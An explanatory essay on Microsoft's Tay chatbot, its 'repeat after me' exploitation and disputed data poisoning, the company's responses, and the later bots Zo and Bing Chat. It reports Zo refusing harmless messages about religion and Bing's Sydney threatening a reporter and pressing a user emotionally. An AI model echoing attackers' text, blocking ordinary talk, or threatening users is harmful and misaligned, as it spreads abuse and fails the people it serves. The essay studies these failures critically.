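# How Microsoft's leaders responded to the failure of the Tay chatbot

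## Tay's release, failure and shutdown

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. The company withdrew it about 16 hours after launch, and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised two days later. Security researchers still list Tay among the main cases of data poisoning, an attack on systems that learn from their users, although it is still unclear how much, if anything, Tay learned from its attackers.

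### Design and persona

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind the company's search engine, Bing. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the project's official site, where Microsoft described Tay as an experiment in "conversational understanding" for Americans aged 18 to 24, the main users of mobile chat services in the country. Users could talk to Tay on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe.

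Tay's persona was a flippant 19-year-old American woman who, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), loved electronic dance music, had a favourite Pokémon and used words such as "swagulated". The article also reports that engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material from professional comedians to give it a basic grasp of language before launch. Unlike older chatbots, which followed scripts, Tay was meant to keep learning patterns from the people who wrote to it. Microsoft promoted this with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

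On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its language to each user. Tailoring changes only the bot's replies to that user, unlike general learning, which changes its replies to everyone. Microsoft did not explain how much Tay did of either on 23 March, which is one reason the cause of the failure is still disputed.

XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft had launched in China in 2014, inspired Tay. Reports of XiaoIce's popularity differ. Lee's apology, which Microsoft published as *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), put its audience at 40 million people. Fortune's launch-day report gave a figure of 15 million, which might be lower because it covered only one social network, Weibo. The technology site Ars Technica reported 40 million conversations rather than people.

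XiaoIce's users had been kind to it. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes New York Times reporting on young Chinese people who turned to XiaoIce after a heartbreak or losing a job, and who often told it "I love you". Microsoft had a similar bot in Japan. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* pointed out that in China and Japan the company had seen nothing like what happened to Tay.

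### How Tay came to post abuse

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed Tay's first day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), from tweets and from threads on the anonymous message board 4chan. The first thread about Tay appeared on /pol/, the board's politics section, at 11:00 (Thomas gives no time zone). Posters there spent almost six hours baiting the bot more or less at random, and by Thomas's account they amused themselves but did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that the trick worked.

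Users needed no technical skill to make Tay post a sentence of their choosing. A user sent Tay the words "repeat after me", Tay agreed, and it then posted the user's next message under its own name. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who noticed the pattern early, wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that the user then shared a screenshot of only the last message, so that the repeated words looked like Tay's own opinion. BuzzFeed News reproduced one such exchange, in which a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then got the remark by using "repeat after me". Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and write a message over it, and users were soon sending it pictures of Hitler.

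Tay also posted offensive replies that users had not dictated. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that Microsoft had deleted the message by the next morning.

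Ottenheimer, who says he analysed tens of thousands of Tay's messages, found that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. He cites the technology site The Verge as having reached the same conclusion. The Verge's article said that many of the nastiest messages were copies, but also that some of the weirder ones had come out unprompted, which Ottenheimer does not mention when quoting it. Business Insider likewise found dictation in some cases and not in others. None of the three published a count.

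Thomas did not think that the Gervais reply showed a corrupted bot. A program trained on a large body of text might well associate Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and the reply wrongly attaches all three to Gervais. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have used the same sentence pattern to say that Gervais learned religion from Jesus. On this reading, the reply was a blunder that nobody had taught Tay. This explanation fits a second reply less easily. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was made up. The message alone is not enough to tell whether Tay took the phrase from that day's attackers, took it from its original training text, or gave a stock joke that would have followed any question of the form "Did X happen?".

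### Whether the attack was data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting a system that learns from its users by deliberately feeding it harmful material. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, defines it more broadly in MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* as an attacker modifying the data behind an AI model, or the labels on that data, which plants a weakness that takes effect later. Echoing a user's words does not meet either definition, because it does not change the bot for the next user.

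MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and names Microsoft as the party that reported it. According to the catalogue, attackers reached Tay through ordinary Twitter messages, and Tay used its conversations as training data. They repeatedly used "repeat after me" to tilt that data towards racist language, which Tay then began to produce unprompted in conversations with innocent users. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) also lists Tay first among its real-world cases of poisoning.

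Microsoft's involvement makes the ATLAS entry somewhat more credible, since only the company could inspect the system. But the final step of the 2020 entry closely follows the wording of a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article that it cites, so the two may not be independent accounts. The article's only example of learned abuse is the Gervais reply.

Thomas at first held the same view, writing that dictated text had entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and recombine it. He soon withdrew this claim because, after some searching, he could not find a dictated phrase that Tay had later reused. He had no access to the code and does not say how far he looked, so he cannot rule out poisoning. Still, poisoning is not necessary to explain the dictated tweets, which, according to BuzzFeed News, include many of Tay's most glaring tweets.

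Microsoft declined to say how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to an NPR report, WBOI's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how another Microsoft chatbot gathers candidate replies from several sources, including a store of past conversations and a neural network that writes new sentences, and then ranks them to choose one. A bot of that kind can carry material from one conversation into another without retraining, by retrieving it from the store. However, the paper came out two years after Tay and does not establish that Tay chose its replies in the same way.

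The origin of Tay's "repeat after me" behaviour is uncertain. Ars Technica wrote that outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had built it in or Tay had learned it. IEEE Spectrum treats it as built in. Thomas agreed in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), reasoning that a program trained to chat would be poor at obeying commands. He thought he had found the source in ALICE, a free chatbot that runs on hand-written rules, each of which pairs something a user might type with an answer. One public copy of the rules has an entry for "repeat after me", and Thomas inferred that Microsoft had used this library, or one like it, and had failed to remove the rule.

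His evidence is weaker than his title suggests. The entry he found answers "repeat after me" with a refusal to play word games, and when he typed the phrase into a live version of ALICE, it returned three dots. Only a neighbouring rule, for "repeat this", produced an echo. Older chatbots did have rules for such phrases, which makes a built-in function the more likely explanation, but the link between ALICE and Tay is a guess.

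### The safeguards Tay had

Tay had some safeguards when Microsoft released it. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had some filters for vulgarity. Ars Technica also observed topic blocking, in which a chatbot refuses to answer or gives a fixed reply when certain words or subjects come up. For example, Tay gave safe, prepared replies to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014.

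It is less clear why Tay changed its answers about Gamergate, an online campaign of harassment against women in the video game industry. Tay at first seemed to tell one user that it supported the campaign, but later sent several people almost identical messages condemning it. The Washington Post took the change as a sign that Tay's staff, which included editors, had begun to intervene during the day, while Thomas attributed the later messages to a rule that developers had written to thwart trolls. The earlier, favourable answer fits the Post's explanation better, unless the rule missed that user's wording.

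Fortune (2016) reported on 24 March that Microsoft had apparently put no automated filters on specific terms, including racist labels. Spokane Public Radio (2016), which carried the same NPR report as WBOI, noted that makers of chatbots usually stop them from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide". These reports need not contradict what BuzzFeed News heard from inside the company, because filters for swear words and questions about Eric Garner would not catch a sentence that praised Hitler without swearing. In the exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, Tay sidestepped an antisemitic prompt in conversation and then posted antisemitism on command, so whatever restrained its own replies seems not to have covered text that it repeated.

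### Shutdown and accidental return

The volume of messages made the damage hard to contain. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) counted more than 96,000 tweets and more than 50,000 followers by 24 March, while IEEE Spectrum reports more than 95,000 tweets. Either total averages about 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, including a call for genocide, and some users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay that the company was editing the bot. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, notes that the deletions were not enough, and Microsoft took Tay offline. Some accounts place the shutdown on Wednesday evening and others on Thursday; 16 hours after the morning launch would be around midnight.

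Microsoft gave its first statement to Business Insider on 24 March. It described Tay as a machine learning project, attributed the inappropriate replies to the way some people were interacting with it, and said that it was making adjustments. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes the next statement, which eWeek received the same day. In it, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Within a day, Microsoft's explanation had shifted from a bot that was still learning to a group of people who had misused one of the bot's functions, which Microsoft had not identified.

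Tay came back online only once, on 30 March, when Microsoft accidentally released it during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Because each tweet mentioned Tay's own username, they appeared in the feeds of its followers, then more than 200,000 people. Microsoft took the bot down again and made the account private. The company had said it intended to re-release Tay once it could make the bot safe, but in December 2016 it released a different chatbot, Zo.

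## How Microsoft's leaders explained the failure, and what critics answered

On 25 March 2016, two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee apologised on Microsoft's blog. He took responsibility for failing to foresee the abuse, but also called it a coordinated attack by a group of users. Critics replied that Microsoft should have expected people to abuse a chatbot on Twitter, and that calling the abuse an attack shifted the blame from Tay's designers to its users.

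### Lee's role

Lee ran about half of Microsoft Research, though news reports often called him the head of all of it. According to Business Insider's *When Microsoft needs a tech 'miracle,' this is the team that answers*, he led Microsoft Research NExT (New Experiences and Technologies), a group of around 500 researchers that he had proposed to give research more practical impact. Jeannette Wing ran the more academic half, and Harry Shum was in charge of the whole division. Tay and XiaoIce both came out of NExT, so Lee was apologising for his own group's project. Microsoft now lists the apology under his later title, corporate vice president of Microsoft Healthcare, which can mislead readers about his job in 2016. A later biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU's *Peter Lee*, still lists Tay and XiaoIce among his projects.

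Teams seeking money from NExT had to set a goal with a yes-or-no answer, and a group of executives decided whether to back it. Lee gave Business Insider the example "can we build a bot that humans will want to interact with every day?" He did not say this was Tay's goal, but in his apology he described Tay's purpose in similar terms, as finding out whether a bot like XiaoIce would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture. A bot could pass either test and still be easy to abuse.

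### Lee's account of the failure

In his post for Microsoft, Lee wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay". He added that the tweets did not represent what Microsoft stood for, "nor how we designed Tay". Critics disputed the claim about design most, because they thought the design was the problem.

Lee then wrote that the team had built "a lot of filtering", done extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. The stated aim of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is different from asking testers to make the bot misbehave. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, but he gave no examples. Once the team felt comfortable with how Tay treated its test users, it chose Twitter to reach a very large group.

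Lee explained what went wrong in a few sentences. He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". A day earlier, a spokesperson had told eWeek only of a "coordinated effort". Lee's wording comes from computer security and makes the episode sound more like a break-in than the spokesperson's did. Russell Thomas's reconstruction of the day only partly supports the word "coordinated", since 4chan posters began sharing instructions only after hours of random baiting.

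Lee never wrote what the vulnerability was, as Vanian (2016) pointed out the same day in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. It might have been the "repeat after me" function, the way Tay learned from users, a gap in the filters or some combination of these. Microsoft may have kept quiet because it was still working on a fix and the details could have helped other attackers. That reason no longer applied once the company gave up on Tay, but the closest thing to an official explanation is still perhaps the entry on Tay in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

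Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values". He did not explain how the company would judge this, and Vanian thought it unclear what would change. Tay returned only once, by accident, on 30 March.

Lee ended the post by arguing that AI systems learn from good and bad interactions alike, so the challenges are "just as much social as they are technical". He wrote that Microsoft would do everything it could to limit technical exploits, but could not fully predict how people would misuse a system "without learning from mistakes". To do AI well, he argued, developers had to try it out with many people, often in public, and improve it step by step. Lee also wanted to do this "without offending people in the process", but if developers can discover some misuses only through mistakes,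 and they make those mistakes in public, some people will probably see something offensive. Releasing a bot to a small group first would reduce that number, but Microsoft had opened Tay to anyone on Twitter on its first day.

### Nadella and Smith

Satya Nadella spoke about Tay on 30 March, the day of its accidental return, at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. The timing was awkward because his opening remarks, which Microsoft published as *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), presented "Conversation as a Platform", a plan to let people control far more of their computing with ordinary language. The company was also announcing tools for developers to build their own bots.

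Satya Nadella wanted bots to improve human experiences, to be trustworthy and to be "inclusive and respectful", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. "Tay was not up to these marks", he said, so Microsoft was going back to the drawing board. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that Tay was "not up to the market", probably a mishearing. The audience laughed when he added that Microsoft wanted technology to get the best of humanity and not the worst. He did not apologise again, according to GamesBeat's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella dances around controversies, but doesn't challenge any head on*.

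In these remarks Nadella judged Tay by Microsoft's own standards, which puts the blame more directly on the company than Lee had. His line about humanity is more ambiguous because it suggests that Tay's abuse came from the public.

Nadella also emailed the Tay team to encourage it to keep going. In February 2017 he told USA Today that leaders should give staff "air cover" while they solve a problem, because people who work in fear do not innovate. This is a reasonable argument about how to treat engineers, who may hide mistakes if they expect punishment, but it does not settle who should answer to the public. If anything, protecting the team leaves more of that responsibility with the executives who backed the project.

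Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave his account in *Tools and Weapons* (2019), written with Carol Ann Browne. His trouble with Tay began when a Beverly Hills lawyer for the singer Taylor Swift emailed him while he was on holiday to object to the bot's name. According to Gadgets 360, the lawyer wrote that the name "Tay" was "closely associated with our client", and argued that Microsoft had broken federal and state law by creating a false link between Swift and the bot. Microsoft's trademark lawyers disagreed, according to GeekWire, but the company did not want a fight and had plenty of other names to choose from.

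Smith treated Tay as XiaoIce under a new name, and took its reception as a sign that tastes in technology differ around the world. He drew two lessons from the withdrawal, one about cross-cultural norms and one about "the need for stronger AI safeguards". The cultural lesson is a weak excuse, because Microsoft knew before launch that the United States differed from China, and Lee gave that difference as the reason for the experiment. Smith conceded more than Lee did by citing the need for stronger safeguards, since Lee had admitted to a single oversight.

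### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar said in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist* that any product manager knows users spoil companies' online stunts. He traced the habit back nearly two decades, to an internet vote for the most beautiful person in which people wrote in Hank the Angry Drunken Dwarf.

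Fortune recalled a closer precedent from 2015. Coca-Cola had launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Tay's users did much the same with "repeat after me", getting a company's account to publish words they had chosen. Microsoft could have learned of the risk from press coverage alone.

There was academic evidence too. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites a 2001 study in which people talking to computer agents tended to dominate them, be rude and assume they were stupid, and a 2015 study in which people regularly swore and used sexual words with chatbots.

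In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), Caroline Sinders, a professional designer and tester of chatbot software, noted that Microsoft had written special answers about Eric Garner but apparently not about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. (Tay's later replies about Gamergate suggest that it had, or soon got, a prepared answer on that subject.) Sinders also thought that putting such a bot on Twitter was a large oversight, because the site had a long history of harassment, especially of women. One of Tay's targets was Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Gamergate supporters had already harassed. Quinn tweeted that designers in 2016 who did not ask how their work could hurt someone had failed.

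The Garner answers are the best evidence of what the team expected. The team probably wouldn't have written a careful reply about a man killed by police unless it expected users to raise race and violence, perhaps in bad faith. Microsoft had therefore foreseen the general kind of trouble Tay ran into, though it could still have missed the particular method, as Lee claimed.

How much this excuses depends on how hard it was to build something better, and bot makers disagreed about that. Parker Higgins, quoted in Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*, thought it was easy to stop a bot from using slurs: "You just add one more line." Rob Dubbin, who made the Twitter bot Olivia Taters, had found it harder. He told the technology site Motherboard, in an interview that Boing Boing (2016) excerpted, that his bot kept producing tweets that got past his filters, so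 he deleted the offensive ones by hand. Both can be right, because blocking slurs is only part of keeping a bot from being offensive.

The lawyer Matt Scherer went further in conceding the difficulty. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), he wrote that it would be exceptionally hard to program a system with all the rules of politeness, because they depend on the situation, differ between cultures and change over time. He added that limits on what a system can learn might also keep it from learning good things, and that a notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would not have stopped anyone who wanted to corrupt it. These are reasons not to expect a perfect filter. They are a weaker defense of the "repeat after me" function, which published users' words, because Microsoft could have removed or restricted it without programming the rules of politeness.

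Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Tay's developers "should have anticipated that Tay might behave in a way they did not anticipate", though they did not think Microsoft needed to foresee the exact attack. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and argue that it always has this sort of vulnerability because its developers cannot be confident about what it will do after release. In a similar warning published in 2008, the three had called ignorance of an artificial agent's eventual behaviour an ethical lapse in itself.

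Lee and these critics agree that developers cannot predict everything a learning chatbot will do with the public. Lee concluded that developers have to release such systems to learn, while Miller and colleagues wanted them run first in a controlled setting with volunteers. They doubted that a university review board, which vets research on people, would have approved the Tay experiment, and they wanted similar review for all learning software that interacts with the public. As a safer model they offered Candid, a social network whose software learned to classify users' posts as negative or positive but wrote nothing itself. Classifying posts does not test whether a bot can hold a conversation, so Candid is not a full substitute. The proposal for volunteers is stronger, although volunteers might not try as hard as 4chan users did unless asked to attack the bot.

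Miller and colleagues also regarded human monitoring during the first 24 hours as a professional minimum, and claimed that it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. That could be true only if people had approved each tweet before Tay posted it. Boing Boing quotes Sarah Jeong, who interviewed Dubbin for Motherboard, as writing that his hands-on approach would be impossible at Tay's speed. It would have been impossible for one hobbyist, but Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, so eight or nine people working at once could have read them all at five seconds a tweet. Busy periods would have needed more staff, and replies would have come more slowly, but the cost seems small for a company of Microsoft's size.

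The weak point in Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's argument is that Tay may not have been learning software in their sense. On his blog Smerity, the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after launch, and that many of its worst tweets came from training data that was already offensive. This would undermine the claim that users taught Tay to be racist, but it would not help Microsoft, which had chosen the training data and could have inspected it. A built-in "repeat after me" function would not help the company either, because its engineers could have found it in an ordinary review of Tay's features. Lee's defence is strongest if Tay did learn from its attackers, because its behaviour would then have been hardest to predict. The warning from Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky also applies most directly in that case.

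### What XiaoIce could have taught the team

The best argument for Microsoft is its experience in Asia, where XiaoIce had been talking to millions of people since 2014 without a comparable scandal. Lee cited this success as background to Tay. Motherboard read the comparison as his attempt to explain how Microsoft seemed to have overlooked the abuse on Twitter.

But XiaoIce had far more protection than Tay. Vanian pointed out that it learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to corrupt it. In a passage that Santa Clara University quotes, the technology site Ars Technica similarly argued that nobody could have taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because censors would have deleted the messages. XiaoIce's team also screened out objectionable material, according to Model View Culture. Its good behaviour was therefore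 poor evidence of how a similar bot would behave on Twitter, where Microsoft would have to do the filtering that Chinese censors had done for XiaoIce.

Neff and Nagy overstate the case when they write that "the same code" worked well in China and became "a racist sociopath" in the United States. Elsewhere they call the code only functionally similar, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how much the two bots shared. They usefully point out that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. A user who gets a bot to write something vile in a private chat has a much smaller audience.

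Censorship cannot fully explain why Microsoft's earlier bots avoided Tay's problems, since one of them ran in Japan, which does not have China's controls on speech. Two quiet launches gave the team some reason for optimism. But the team knew that the American setting was, in Lee's words, "radically different", so it had no good grounds for assuming that the new users would be as kind as the old ones.

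### Responsibility and blame

According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph predicted that Microsoft would present Tay as a good idea that had failed and turn the discussion to how hateful people on Twitter were. Much of the press did focus on the users. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) reports on 56 news stories from 13 Spanish- and English-language outlets, coded by three people. Journalists held Twitter users responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. About a third of the stories described an orchestrated attack, and 21% repeated lines from Nadella's speech at Build. A third presented Tay as a person or a "baby robot" whom users had harmed, while only 12% treated women or ethnic and religious minorities as the ones harmed.

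The sample is small and leans towards outlets read in Spain. It also starts in April, so it leaves out the first week, when Sinders and others published their criticism. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the media adopted Microsoft's version of events. Their figures fit this, and by April every reporter could have read Lee's post, but journalists could also have decided independently to blame the users. Santa Clara University made the opposite complaint at the time, that many stories ignored the deliberate manipulation and treated Tay as reflecting online conversation in general.

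Neff and Nagy write that Lee blamed users, and link this to a common belief that technology goes wrong when somebody uses it improperly. They looked at 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and found that some people saw the bot as a victim of human nastiness and others as a threat to humanity. They reject both views and argue for "symbiotic agency", meaning that Tay's behaviour came from its designers, its users and its software acting together. This is a sensible description of the causes, but it is less useful for deciding who should have prevented the outcome. Their summary of Lee also needs qualifying, because he accepted responsibility in the same paragraph in which he described the attack.

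Those two statements are compatible. Even if users set out to make Tay offensive, Microsoft could still be at fault for making it easy. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who thought that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", saw no conflict between them. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she quoted Lee's lines about the attack and about full responsibility together, and praised the company for owning its mistake. She was answering a colleague who had argued that nobody blames Photoshop for what people make with it. She replied that Photoshop is a tool people use to make their own things, whereas Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and invited the public to talk to, so Microsoft was responsible for what it did.

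Scherer reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons. It may be impossible to trace where a system learned something, and if its behaviour comes from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor liable. People may also teach a system something bad without meaning to, or without knowing that it is learning from them. He expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption, but warned that the secrecy and complexity of AI systems would make this duty hard to enforce.

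Lee accepted less than the phrase "full responsibility" suggests. He took responsibility "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but did not mention the decision to start on Twitter or explain why Tay stayed online for 16 hours. Miller and colleagues noted that his post left it unclear how closely anyone was watching the account, or whether Microsoft acted because of the tweets or the outcry over them.

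Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues distinguish responsibility from accountability. In their view, everyone who shaped Tay's behaviour shares some responsibility for it, including the users, who must answer for their own messages. Only those who designed the bot and released it to the public are accountable, which includes a duty to explain and justify what happened. By that standard, Lee's apology was sincere enough but incomplete, because he accepted the blame for an oversight without saying what it was.

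## How Zo and Bing Chat were tested and released

Lee had argued that chatbots improve by meeting many people, often in public, and Microsoft's next chatbots tested that claim. In October 2016, seven months after Tay, Lili Cheng, who ran the FUSE Labs group at Microsoft Research, told VentureBeat that the company was doing other experiments but wanted to "test it out first in a more private way". She still wanted to learn from users. She said a new bot is not very good at first, and its makers need to get people using it, make mistakes and find the problems. She worried that a big company can push social software too hard instead of letting it grow. Her position was between Lee's and that of critics such as Miller and colleagues, who wanted trials with volunteers first.

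### Zo's launch

Zo appeared on the messaging app Kik in early December 2016. People had to sign up for an invitation, according to ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay*. Tay had started on Twitter and several other services at once, and eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* treated Zo's release on a single platform as a sign of caution. Using only Kik also limited the possible damage, because chats there were private.

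Microsoft (2016) formally introduced Zo on 13 December in an article about the company's plans for AI. The article traced Microsoft's chatbots from XiaoIce to the Japanese bot Rinna and then to Zo, but left out Tay. Zo had by then talked to more than 100,000 people in the United States. Over 5,000 of them had chatted with it for more than an hour at a stretch, and one conversation had lasted 1,229 turns and nearly ten hours. Microsoft presented these figures as achievements.

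By September 2017 Microsoft had also released Zo on Facebook Messenger and GroupMe, and it later brought the bot to Skype and Twitter.

### How topic blocking worked

Microsoft said Zo had "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation. The most visible was topic blocking, which Tay had used for only a few subjects. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that when a reporter asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo replied that politics was not something to discuss casually. Zo also would not discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

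Some of these refusals were probably stored sentences. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) quoted Zo's answer to a question about Donald Trump: "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." Seven months later, another reporter typed only "Sarah palin" and got the same sentence, which Neowin's *Shades of Tay* reproduced.

*Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, published by Quartz in 2018, gives the clearest example of how Zo avoided sensitive subjects. Its writer had tested Zo on and off for more than a year. When she typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo answered, "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she added "for being Muslim", Zo replied, "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". One flagged term was apparently enough to trigger a refusal, whatever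 the rest of the message said. If the user kept returning to the subject, Zo ended the conversation.

Microsoft told Quartz that it used machine learning, semantic models, rules and live human intervention, so Zo may not have relied only on a list of words, although it behaved much as if it did.

### Blocking too little and too much

In July 2017 Zo told a reporter that the Quran was "very violent" after four messages, according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft's chatbot Zo calls the Quran violent*. The reporter had asked what Zo thought about healthcare, and Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." The question contained no religious term, so a filter on users' messages would have found nothing to block. A filter on Zo's own replies should have stopped the answer, unless it looked for the usual spelling and missed "quaran". Zo also offered an opinion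 on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter sent only his name, so there was a gap in the blocked topics as well.

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, and that it had built Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and some private chats. The remark about the Quran may well have come from that material. If so, a social chatbot could insult a religion without being attacked by 4chan users, and Lee's emphasis on an attack seems less adequate as a general explanation. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had taken action, and it kept Zo running.

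Quartz, by contrast, complained that Zo shut down harmless talk. When the writer told Zo that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", the bot brushed her off, but it gave a friendly reply to a message about going to church on Sunday. Quartz noticed that nearly all the blocked subjects matched the abuse that users had sent to Tay. Microsoft had apparently tried to keep out antisemites and people hostile to Muslims, but this made the bot rude to Jewish and Muslim teenagers. The company declined to say why "bar mitzvah" drew a negative response.

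A filter that relies on a list of words can miss abuse or block innocent messages. Adding words to the list catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent messages, because the same words appear in both. Quartz gave the example of "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here", which contain the same sensitive word. To tell them apart, software has to interpret the whole sentence and often the surrounding conversation, which is much harder than spotting a word.

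Microsoft had more reason to block too much than too little, because an insult that got through could embarrass the company around the world, while a teenager whose harmless message was brushed off probably suffered it alone. But Zo both let insults through and brushed off harmless messages, which suggests that the words in a message were a poor guide to whether it would offend people, and that a longer or shorter list of blocked words would not have solved the problem.

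Zo's record only partly supports Lee's view. The Quran remark came to light only after release, as he would have expected. But the blanket refusals stayed mostly unchanged during the year or so that Quartz tested the bot, even though Microsoft said it was working with over 100 million conversations. Zo became less abrupt about some terms, including "Jews" and "Arabs", shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment. Public use alone did not correct the refusals, because someone at the company had to recognize them as a fault, and the people running the filter may have thought it was succeeding.

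Lee's argument also did not distinguish between letting developers learn from the public and letting the bot do so, though a company can do the first without the second. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, lets its bots remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything before the bot uses it with other people. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that users organised on 4chan had tried several times to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Developers can study such attempts on a public chatbot without exposing the next user to the results.

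Microsoft closed Zo in stages during 2019. The bot stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik in March, on Facebook in July and on GroupMe in September. Microsoft seems to have given no public reason.

### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

Microsoft released Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) said that it needed real-world feedback to improve its models and would extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) reports that experts began red teaming the underlying OpenAI model (trying to make it produce harmful answers) in late summer 2022, then did the same with the Bing product before the preview opened.

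Within days, the bot had a long exchange with Matt O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, in which it complained about news coverage of its mistakes, threatened to expose him and compared him to Hitler. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien also reported that Microsoft had tried a prototype called Sydney in India. The bot called itself Sydney in a conversation with the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose, declared its love for him and insisted that he did not love his spouse. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love, according to *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), an NPR report carried by GBH.

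Microsoft offered an explanation on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The Bing team wrote that the model could lose track of what it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. The team added that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. That does not fit O'Brien's experience well, since the bot became defensive after only a handful of questions about its errors. There had apparently been a warning in November 2022, when a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving and posted hostile replies from it. It is unclear how much the Bing team knew about this.

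Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to Bing for hours about personal matters. He had some reason to expect Bing's users to behave differently from Zo's, since Bing was a search tool and Zo a companion. But Microsoft had advertised Zo's ten-hour conversation and knew that thousands of people would chat with a bot for more than an hour.

Mehdi did not regret the release. He said that lab testing could find only some problems, and that the bad cases were a handful among a million "tester previews". That count would leave out anyone who had a disturbing conversation and told nobody. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering at Microsoft, made a similar case in August 2023 in CTech's *Bird's eye view*. She said her team had worked on the technology for a long time, "but it was not fully tested until it reached the users". Every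 day the team studied examples that people had shared, looked for patterns and adjusted the system.

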